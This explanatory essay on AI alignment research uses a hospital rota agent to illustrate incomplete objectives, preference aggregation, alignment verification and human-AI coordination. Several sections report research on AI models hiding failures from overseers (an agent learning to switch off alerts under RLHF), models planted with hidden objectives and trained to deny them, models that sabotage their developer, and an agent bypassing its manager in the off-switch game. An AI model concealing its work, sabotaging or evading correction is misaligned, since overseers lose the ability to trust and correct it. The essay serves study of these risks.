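They wrote before today's language models, which have learned a great deal about what people condemn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan, Carroll and colleagues, credited such models with rudimentary moral reasoning but found them unreliable on subtle questions. A current model would probably advise going around the vase, though coding agents still misread requests and users have to correct them. But an agent can know a norm without giving it weight. The rota agent may be able to explain why twelve night shifts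 are unfair to a junior nurse, but its points will still favour rota A.

When an employer can measure only part of a job, economists also suggest that a fixed salary may work better than a bonus. A bonus for test scores, for example, draws teachers' effort away from creative problem-solving. On the ward, the equivalent would be to weaken the three-point penalty for agency shifts. Rest and fairness are harder to measure than agency spending, so a strong incentive to cut that spending will reduce them. Another idea is to reward the machine for the wider results of its work, which economists compare to selling the firm to the agent. The rota agent's score could include resignations and sick leave, although these show up months later and have many other causes.

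### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The written objective includes only some of the attributes. The machine gradually changes the world to raise its score on that objective until it can raise it no further.

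Suppose the ward has 12 units of staff time to divide among cover, accuracy (such as double-checking drug charts) and rest. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to any of them adds less value than the one before. The company's written objective has the same form but leaves out rest.

| Cover, accuracy, rest | Written score | True value |
|---|---|---|
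| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The first two units taken from rest barely reduce the true value, but the last two reduce it by almost a full point. An agent that stopped halfway would do little harm, so a more capable optimiser makes the outcome worse. A manager who judged the agent by its early results would see little wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly to increase an attribute the objective includes, which would raise the score, so it would not yet have settled. This holds for any objective that rewards more of each attribute it mentions.

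In the example the loss stops at 1.1 points because rest cannot go below zero. The main theorem gives the conditions for losses without limit:

- If someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level of true value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute that the objective omits has a sufficiently low floor.

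Under these conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. For example, suppose that rest can fall below zero because staff can lose sleep, and that *x* units of cover, accuracy or rest are worth 1 − e⁻ˣ. With six units each of cover and accuracy and none of rest, the written score and the true value are both about 1.995. If the agent then takes six more units from rest and gives three each to cover and accuracy, the written score rises slightly to 1.9998, while the true value falls to about −400.

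The compactness condition fails if the manager values every unit of time equally, whatever the ward spends it on. Moving time from rest to cover would then leave her no worse off. The theorem therefore depends on something like diminishing returns, which seems a safe assumption about sleep. It also assumes that the machine optimises completely and that nobody intervenes, which are less safe assumptions about a real ward.

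An objective can also be wrong in ways other than omission. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents trained on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and sorts the flaws into three kinds. A proxy may give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong thing, or cover too narrow a part of the world. On the ward, these could be an excessive penalty for agency shifts, a fairness measure that counts nights but ignores who has small children, and a score that ignores everything after the end of the month.

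A proxy can also reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches the real goal earns a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives the agent M/20 per time step for staying at a useful halfway point, the agent will stay there permanently, because pursuing the real goal would earn less on average. If it succeeded once every 100 time steps, for example, it would average only about M/100. A rota agent that earned a small reward for each nurse who confirmed her availability might similarly keep collecting confirmations and never finish the rota.

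### Updating the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If rest must stay at four units, any gain in the written score is a real gain. But the machine then has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is for the person to keep rewriting the objective. Each time, she names the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use up. Suppose the ward has drifted to 6 units of cover, 5 of accuracy and 1 of rest, with a value of 5.7. The manager tells the agent to improve rest and accuracy. It moves a unit from cover to rest, and the value rises to 5.9. But if she left it with the same goal, the agent would go on until cover reached zero and the value fell to 4.9, so she has to replace the instruction in time.

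The guarantee of improvement holds only if the machine is efficient, taking from unmentioned attributes only to benefit the ones she named. If the machine might destroy a great deal of rest for a tiny gain in cover, her safest policy is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with how often she intervenes, and it must not obstruct her changes. Above all, she has to keep watching, which uses up some of the time the machine was supposed to save. Combining the two remedies gives the best result in theory, but it needs the assumptions behind both. If she repeatedly names the attributes she cares about most and least and the machine holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state.

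A machine could also delay some decisions until it knows more about the objective. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes an assistance game in which the machine learns the true reward function only after a delay. The machine's best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to serve a range of possible objectives later. The rota agent might leave night shifts in the rota's final week unassigned until the manager has said more about fairness, though staff who need to arrange childcare would also have to wait.

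### Whether there is one reward function to learn

All these remedies assume that the manager has a true value function, even if she can state only parts of it at a time. Tan and colleagues challenge that assumption. Suppose one rota gives a nurse the weekends she needs to visit her dying mother, while another keeps her on the ward, where the patients need her experience. The manager may be unable to rank them. If she found them equally good, saving one agency shift would settle the matter, but it doesn't. No single number for each rota can represent her position, because if the numbers were equal, the saving would make one rota better, and if they differed, one would have been better from the start. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments showing that people have such gaps.

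A reward that a machine adds up step by step cannot easily capture the value of keeping a promise, such as giving someone Christmas off in return for working Easter, unless the description of each state records the promise. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person systematically acts against what she wants. To model human behaviour, Tan and colleagues would start by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention.

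Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, and lower their expectations to match what they can get. A manager who has gone without enough experienced nurses for years may stop asking for them, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should adopt her lowered expectations. The assistant may also cause the change, by accustoming her to cheap rotas. The learning guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not cover this case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a 2001 proposal by George to judge such changes by people's second-order preferences, meaning what they want to want. Under this proposal, if the manager has grown indifferent to fairness but wishes she still cared, her earlier preference should take priority. This works as long as her second-order preference has not changed too.

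*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the most sweeping argument, which has three parts. First, facts about what people choose do not establish what a machine ought to do. Second, Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and if he was right, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Third, widespread use of AI changes what the words in an objective mean. For example, the manager's approval may at first show that she has read a draft rota, but after six months of decent rotas she may be approving them without reading them.

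Spizzirri argues that a specification fails once it stops responding to the activity it governs, and that periodic retraining only installs "a fresher dead snapshot". The same criticism would apply to the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since the machine pursues a fixed target between updates. How much this matters depends on how long the machine acts alone. Spizzirri accepts that fixed objectives are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. The alternative is a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one.

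Defenders of assistance games can reply that the game does not need a complete ranking. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep the game but allow the person to have incomparable options. They prove that someone choosing between such options will look irrational to a machine that models her preferences as a complete ranking, because she may choose differently on different days. In the off-switch game, the agent bypasses a manager who errs too often. If it counts her reversals between two incomparable rotas as errors, it could bypass her even though she made no mistake. An agent whose model allows for incomparable options can interpret the reversals correctly and leave the choice to her.

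Spizzirri answers that when the machine has to act, it must still use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer a question about every action. This is a serious problem for a content filter that handles millions of posts, but not for a ward manager who compares three drafts once a month and would have faced the same hard choice without the machine. Tan and colleagues also concede that a single reward function can serve in narrow settings where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Their version of a good assistant keeps the central feature of the assistance game, because it does not assume it knows what the person wants. The extended game still leaves open what an assistant should do when it is changing the preferences it learns from.

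### Several people, one rota

So far the manager has been the only judge, but the nurses want predictable weekends, the patients want someone experienced at three in the morning, and the software company wants the hospital to renew its licence. Only the manager and the hospital are currently principals, but the hospital could decide that the agent should also act for the nurses and patients. It would then need a way to combine what they want.

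#### Adding up preferences

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the usual argument for combining people's utilities in a weighted sum. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the machine's obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with fixed weights. The theorem does not supply the weights, and they can determine which outcome the machine prefers.

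| Rota | Manager | Nurses | Patients | Sum, equal weights | Sum, manager counted twice | Sum, patients counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| Most even | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Most experience at night | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 21 | 28 |

Each weighting leads to a different rota. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who does not know which person she will be should treat every position as equally likely. But equal weights mean little until someone has decided that a point for a nurse is worth the same as a point for a patient. The assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs is also doubtful on a ward where the manager and the nurses disagree about how many errors tired people make.

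Developers already aggregate preferences, often without describing it that way. A common method of training language models pools the judgements of many human raters and rewards the kinds of answers they preferred. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points based on its place in each voter's ranking. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the trained system will not avoid it. Designers can instead give more say to the people a decision affects most, or give some of them a veto. That may be fairer, but someone has to justify the choice of rule.

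Adding up preferences also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In a second paper from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues show that people's work reveals their real preferences if they obtain a large enough share of the total reward themselves before the machine takes over. If nurses arranged most of their own shifts and the agent filled in the rest, their choices would be good evidence of what they wanted. The method would provide no evidence of what patients want, because patients don't arrange shifts.

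#### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues propose that a machine should meet the standards of its role instead of satisfying anyone's preferences. People have a fair idea of what makes a good rota clerk, even when they disagree about a particular rota. A good clerk respects rest rules, doesn't punish people for being agreeable, and refuses to falsify hours for the manager. Describing these standards takes far less information than describing everyone's preferences in full. The proposal also fits current practice, since raters who compare a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they personally want.

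The weakness is that a role's standards can conflict, and the role does not rank them. Spizzirri observes that telling a system to be both helpful and harmless does not resolve the conflict between the two. One solution is to rank the instructions strictly. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the system prompt could take absolute priority over users' requests, whatever the benefit to the user. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions written by whoever deploys the model. Ranking it first makes the system predictable but gives great power to whoever writes it, so if the software company does, its instructions take priority over the hospital's wishes.

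#### Negotiated agreements

Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate which standards a role should carry. On the ward, staff representatives and management could agree that nobody works more than six nights a month and that every night shift includes an experienced nurse. Agreeing on these rules should be easier than agreeing on a common scale of value, because the two sides would not have to decide how much a night's sleep is worth in pounds. Each side can also ask the other to justify a rule. The approach does not rely on developers being impartially benevolent, which Tan and colleagues consider unrealistic because developers have to raise money and compete.

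Unequal bargaining power is one problem, because ward staff may agree to harsh terms when local unemployment is high. Another is that patients come and go and seldom have a say. If the parties cannot agree, Tan and colleagues suggest using rules that they would hypothetically accept, or giving each party a separate system where its use hardly affects anyone else. The first option requires someone, perhaps the developer, to decide what people would have accepted. Separate systems would help little on the ward, because if one nurse's AI assistant gets her out of a night shift, someone else has to work it.

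Even a successful agreement would have gaps, as all contracts do. The six-night limit might not cover what to do when a third of the staff catch flu. Managers and nurses can take a dispute over this to a union official or a tribunal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether people will also need to create special legal institutions to settle what a machine's instructions imply.

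## Why a shared objective is hard to verify

Suppose the manager, the nurses and the hospital agree on what makes a good rota, and the software company says it has rebuilt the agent to pursue it. In a month with plenty of staff, the old and new agents might publish the same rota, because the ward can fill every shift, spread the nights fairly and avoid agency nurses all at once. The manager could watch the agent do well for months without learning which objective it has. She would find out when a third of the staff caught flu and the ward could no longer do all three, but a poor rota would also do more harm then.

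Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so longer observation does not by itself verify a shared objective. A function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. To tell two objectives apart, the manager has to find situations where they would lead to different choices.

### A test made of questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest list of such choices. They compare it to a driving test, because the tester can put the same few questions to any machine. She only has to establish that every policy that is best under the machine's reward function is also best under hers, and she can do this without working out the machine's whole reward function.

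Suppose a manager scores a rota by adding 2 points for each unit of cover and 1 for each unit of fairness. A rota with three units of cover and none of fairness, written (3, 0), is worth 6 to her. The machine has its own weights, which she cannot see, so she asks it to choose between pairs of rotas.

| Choice | Worth to the manager | What the machine's weight ratio must be if it agrees with her |
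|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) over (0, 5) | 6 against 5 | Above 1.67 |
| (0, 5) over (2, 0) | 5 against 4 | Below 2.5 |
| (0, 9) over (4, 0) | 9 against 8 | Below 2.25 |

Let *c* be the machine's weight on cover and *f* its weight on fairness. The ratio is *c*/*f*, and hers is 2. If the machine agrees with her on the first two questions, then 3*c* > 5*f* > 2*c*. This is possible only if both weights are positive, and it puts the machine's ratio between 1.67 and 2.5.

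Whether that interval is narrow enough depends on which rotas the ward might have to choose between. Given (5, 0) and (1, 9), the manager would choose the second, which is worth 11 to her, over the first, which is worth 10. A machine with weights of 2.4 and 1 passes the first two questions but scores these rotas at 12 and 11.4, so it would choose the first. That machine fails the third question. Any machine that passes all three will make this choice as she would, even though she never learns its exact ratio.

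In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, and two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. Brown and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulation, where a program with a known reward function stood in for the person. One six-question test classified every machine correctly. When real people supplied the preferences in a pilot study, the resulting test was 72 per cent accurate.

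The proof requires the machine's answers to come from the same reward function as its actions. The reward function of the company's original agent gives weight to cover and none to fairness. If the agent answered from that function, it would prefer (2, 0) to (0, 5) and fail the second question. If it instead gave the answers it predicted the manager would like, it would pass all three questions and go on publishing unfair rotas. Her inequalities would then describe its model of her, and she would learn nothing from them about the objective behind the rotas.

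She could ignore what the agent says and give it made-up staffing problems to see what it does. Brown and colleagues show that actions alone can never verify alignment exactly, because a machine that acts well in a situation once may act differently the next time. Such tests can still be informative. The best of their three shortcuts for choosing test situations was nearly perfect in small grid worlds. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments would be enough to check a rational machine across an infinite family of others. But the tester would have to know what the machine would do in every situation in both environments, which isn't possible for an agent built on a language model.

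The method also assumes that the person and the machine describe the world with the same features. An agent could have exactly the right weights but call a rota fair whenever everyone works the same number of nights, even if parents of small children get the worst ones. The agent counts such a rota as (2, 3), worth 7, while the manager counts it as (2, 1), worth 5, and would prefer a rota that counts as (3, 0), worth 6. The three questions are about weights, so they cannot reveal this fault in how the agent measures fairness.

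A feature that appears in none of the questions, such as experience at night, is a greater danger, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that a machine may deplete whatever its objective omits. Brown and colleagues reply that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's choices and then ask for new features. That helps only if the manager's choices involve the missing feature.

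### Rewarding what looks good

In these tests the person sees both options in full. A ward manager sees the finished rota and a log, but not every message the agent sent. Developers train language models on human raters' comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many of these raters also see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that if people see only part of the work, RLHF teaches the system to maximise how good the work looks to them.

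Suppose an agent tries to arrange a shift swap so that an experienced nurse can work on Saturday night. The attempt succeeds half the time, and a successful swap is worth 6. A failed swap leaves both nurses thinking they have the night off. If an alert appears in the log, the manager can repair some of the damage, and the result is worth −4. If the agent has switched alerts off, the result is worth −6.

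When the log is empty, the manager has to guess what happened. She assigns a probability of one quarter to a hidden failure, worth −6, and three quarters to the agent never having tried, worth 0. Her expected value for an empty log is therefore −1.5.

| Agent's habit | Success | Failure | True average | Average as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts on | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alerts off | 6 | −6 (looks like −1.5) | 0 | 2.25 |

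The agent will learn from her feedback to switch alerts off. It need not intend to mislead her, since it has learned only which habit she prefers. She would prefer the honest habit only if she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above two thirds. Lang and colleagues' own example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. In their simulation, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

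They call this fault "deceptive inflation", because the person comes to overrate the work. Too much suspicion can cause the opposite fault, which they call "overjustification". If the manager assumes that a silent agent is idle, the agent may learn to send her long reports on every successful swap, although she would be better off without them. Their main theorem applies when each state of the world always looks the same to the person. In that case, if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two faults.

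Designers could tell the learning algorithm what the person can see and what she believes about the rest. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version with this information found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the feedback was ambiguous. On the ward, a successful swap looks the same whether alerts were on or off, so the manager's choices reveal only an average value for the two. An algorithm could conclude that she places a high value on successes with the alerts off, and her comparisons would not contradict this. Designers would also need to know what each person thinks when she sees an empty log.

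Lang and colleagues suggest adding some complete but expensive inspections, or letting people question the system about what they could not see. Questioning works only if the system answers truthfully, and AI agents sometimes misreport their work. People can also misjudge what they see in full. Software developers, for example, have been wrong about whether AI tools made their own work faster.

### A helpful assistant can also hide things

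*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows why the manager would sometimes be wrong to treat concealment as a sign of a bad objective. The paper studies assistance games in which the person and the machine each see only part of the world. An action counts as interference if the machine could have taken another action that had the same effects but left the person better informed.

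A machine that shares the user's reward often has good reason to inform her. In one example, an assistant installs a program on a computer with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment worth +1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she shouldn't run it, because the average payoff is −0.5. A log would let her run it only when the installation had succeeded, raising the average to +0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on before installing the program.

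In another example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but has no way to tell her. Its best action is to remove the incompatible ones from the list, so that whatever she picks will work. Each removal, taken alone, leaves her with less information. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

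Emmons and colleagues prove that when the person interprets each action in light of the whole policy, at least one optimal pair of policies never withholds information. The assistant also doesn't need to remove anything from the list if it can send her unlimited messages that take no effort to send or read. They add that real messages take effort to read and that people can misunderstand them.

These results assume a person who makes the best use of what she sees. If she makes mistakes, the assistant can have another reason to withhold information. In one example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short page shows only which setting is better. The user is "noisily rational", as in the off-switch game, so she errs more often when the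 options look close. With the short page, she compares an average of 4 with 0 and earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, chooses wrongly in about a quarter of those cases, and earns about 3.86 on average. An assistant acting in her interests would therefore show her the short page.

An assistant might even disguise the options to find out what someone wants. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two computers of the same type, who picks the one she likes better. If the assistant makes one look like a different type, it learns which type she prefers and can choose well for her later. The assistant doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences directly.

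If the manager discovers that the rota agent left three nurses off a list of people available on Sunday, she learns little about its objective. The nurses may have reached their legal limit on hours, or they may have the highest overtime rates. To tell which, she would need to know the rule that produced the list.

### How much communication agreement needs

The manager and the agent could instead exchange messages until their judgements match. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies the minimum amount of communication this takes. Its model has N parties, some human and some machine, and M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The parties start with different information and possibly different beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, the scores any two of them expect are, with high probability,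 within a small tolerance ε of each other.

Nayebi proves that for some sets of objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The formula leaves out a constant, so its results are useful mainly for comparison. With base-2 logarithms, five objectives, two parties and a tolerance of one sixteenth give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. Halving the tolerance raises this to 100. Adding ten nurses to the conversation, with the original tolerance, raises it to 2,880. By this measure, adding people increases the burden far more than adding precision does.

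A stronger bound holds for a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only a little and the parties first work out a common starting point in a particular way. These methods need at least on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of possible states for the objective with the fewest, and ν measures how far apart the parties' beliefs were at the start. For example, if each way of filling 336 places from a pool of 30 nurses counts as a state, and none is ruled out, D is about 10^496.

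The model assumes perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power, messages that always arrive intact, and no attempts to mislead. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard to reach even then, real conditions can only make it harder. This is right for the hardest problems, but the theorems only prove that such problems exist, and a particular ward's objectives could be much simpler.

Machines also start with some knowledge. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary for a general audience, drew the objection that 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text) already carry about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. A language model that has read about shift work may need few messages to learn that nurses dislike twelve nights in a month. The lower bound still applies to the total information needed, but the manager doesn't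 have to supply all of it.

Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values and concentrate their checks on dangerous situations, because random checks tend to miss rare dangers. If one rota in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake, a manager who inspects 100 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that parties can agree on the best action and still do badly, even when pooling what they know would have given a nearly perfect result. Suppose the manager and the agent each hold a secret digit, and the right answer is the last digit of the sum. Each thinks all ten answers are equally likely, so they agree at once that no answer is better than another. Their joint guess will be right one time in ten, but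 it would have been right every time if they had told each other their digits.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Developers can examine a model more closely than a ward manager can. In an alignment audit, investigators look for objectives or habits that a model's developer did not intend. Researchers test these audits by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

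Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a blind audit of this kind in 2025. The model's hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents took the investigators' role in the same exercise. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search through the model's training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic also built a replica of the model, and testers who could only converse with it did not expose its goal. A hospital that rents a rota agent would normally have the same limited access as those testers.

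A single model is a small sample, and larger tests followed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 language models and trained the models to deny them. The behaviours included flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded about 37 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation, and just over 50 per cent with the best tools, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts.

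The average covers large differences between behaviours. The investigator found flattery easily because it appeared in almost every reply. One model gave glowing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator often missed this in ordinary conversation, but caught it with a tool that made the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. In one group of models, a tool that interprets internal activity raised the detection rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent.

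Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. The investigator often gave up on a good tool after five or ten uses, followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour without recognising it as the target. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn against judging a tool only by whether its output contains the answer.

Even at these measured success rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and an audit would find it 37 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability only to about 6.5 per cent. If the audit found half of all hidden objectives, a clean result would lower it to about 5.3 per cent. A clean result from a real audit is weaker evidence still, because real auditors do not know whether there is something to find and cannot count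 one correct guess in ten as a success.

False alarms are also a problem. *AuditBench* contains only models with planted behaviours, so its success rate does not show how often an investigator would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns auditors that a model with no planted behaviour will still invent a goal if told it has one. These invented goals tend to be generic and to change between answers, while a model with a real hidden behaviour tends to name the same specific one repeatedly. The paper therefore tells auditors to look for consistency and give little weight to a single confession.

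In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models that had learned to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The result is evidence that this audit would catch open sabotage, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

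Audits of ordinary models address a different question, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. *Gram*, published by Google DeepMind in May 2026, reports on Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage. It found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs and attributed many of the cases to "overeagerness", meaning that the models played a role or pursued the task too zealously. A rota agent with that fault could cancel a nurse's approved leave to fill the last empty shift, even if it had no hidden objective.

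## Experiments in games where people and machines act together

If next month's rota goes badly, the ward manager can't easily tell whether the agent has the wrong objective or has the right one but keeps getting in her way. For example, it might move a nurse to Tuesday just as she moves the same nurse to Wednesday.

Researchers use games to separate these two kinds of failure. In a cooperative game, the experimenter writes the scoring rule, explains it to the person, and usually trains the machine on the same rule. If the pair scores badly, the experimenter can look at how the partners coordinated, because both were meant to pursue the same goal. Two of the games below hide the goal from the machine, as in an assistance game, but the experimenter still knows it and can measure how close the pair came to achieving it.

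### Overcooked and the trouble with self-play

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a chaotic kitchen. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, the chefs keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can serve a dish without the other's help.

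Programs that beat experts at games such as Go learned largely by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why this training works better for playing against people than for playing with them. In the competitive example, the machine expects a perfect opponent and picks a move that should earn it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the machine gets 7 instead. In the cooperative example, the machine expects a perfect partner and picks the move that could earn them both 8. If the partner then makes the wrong choice, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

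Self-play also produces private conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, programs that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this. In an Overcooked kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved in only one direction during each part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

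To address this, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: the new one, a self-play agent, or an agent that had trained in a population of other agents. Overall, the new agent scored significantly higher than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases it also did better with people than people did with each other.

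Its lead was smaller than with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them, for instance by staying out of a corner that a self-play agent always walked through. A team can therefore get a decent score even if only the person adapts.

An inaccurate model of a human partner can also be worse than a crude one. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that calculated its moves from a prediction of its partner's. It did well when the prediction was exactly right, but got stuck in loops when they gave it a model of a slightly different partner.

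### Training with varied partners

Recording people is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked whether a wide enough range of artificial partners could replace the recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that each settles on its own conventions, and saves a copy of each at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. The resulting 96 partners range from unskilled to expert. A new agent then trains with all of them. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

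Training with unskilled partners greatly improved the new agent's results. With a simulated human partner, its team delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game. That fell to 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left the half-trained and untrained copies out of training. With a partner that acted at random, leaving them out lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played with agents from every training method, and after every two games said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model, and people strongly preferred it. The human model was built from little data, though, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen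 and set half of the data aside for testing. The result is good evidence that training with varied partners can work better than using a small amount of human data, but weaker evidence about how it compares with using a large amount.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a later method that searches for partners with different conventions instead of relying on chance to produce them. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the CoMeDi agent beat 3.25, people's average score with an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

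Some of the early failures may have had little to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person leaves plates on several counters, the agents that Carroll and colleagues made public can end up standing in a corner or repeatedly picking up and putting down the same onion. This happens even in the simplest kitchen, where either chef can do every step alone. The agents still have everything they need to make soup, so the more likely explanation is that their training never included a kitchen in that state. A low score with people can therefore reflect an unfamiliar situation as well as an unfamiliar partner. Carroll and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2019 and wanted to try training a single agent in many kitchens.

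In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the environments used in training. They count more than 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked, almost all of which test agents in the same kitchens they trained in. Their method trains a pool of partners across computer-generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with those partners across many kitchens. The agent must also predict the game's next state, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. It scored clearly lower with unfamiliar partners when trained without this prediction task.

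In the main test, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Four of the other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, had trained in those kitchens, while the new agent had not trained in either. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with each other in 100 other new kitchens, where the agents trained in a single kitchen failed. These results are the best evidence so far that an agent can learn to coordinate in general, though the only task was still making soup.

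### When people prefer a lower-scoring partner

In the studies by Strouse and Zhang and their colleagues, people liked the highest-scoring agent best, but in a well-known 2021 study of Hanabi by Siu and colleagues, people's preferences did not match team scores. Other research suggests that people would rather play with an agent that follows fixed rules than with one that has learned its own strategy, because they find the rule-following agent easier to predict.

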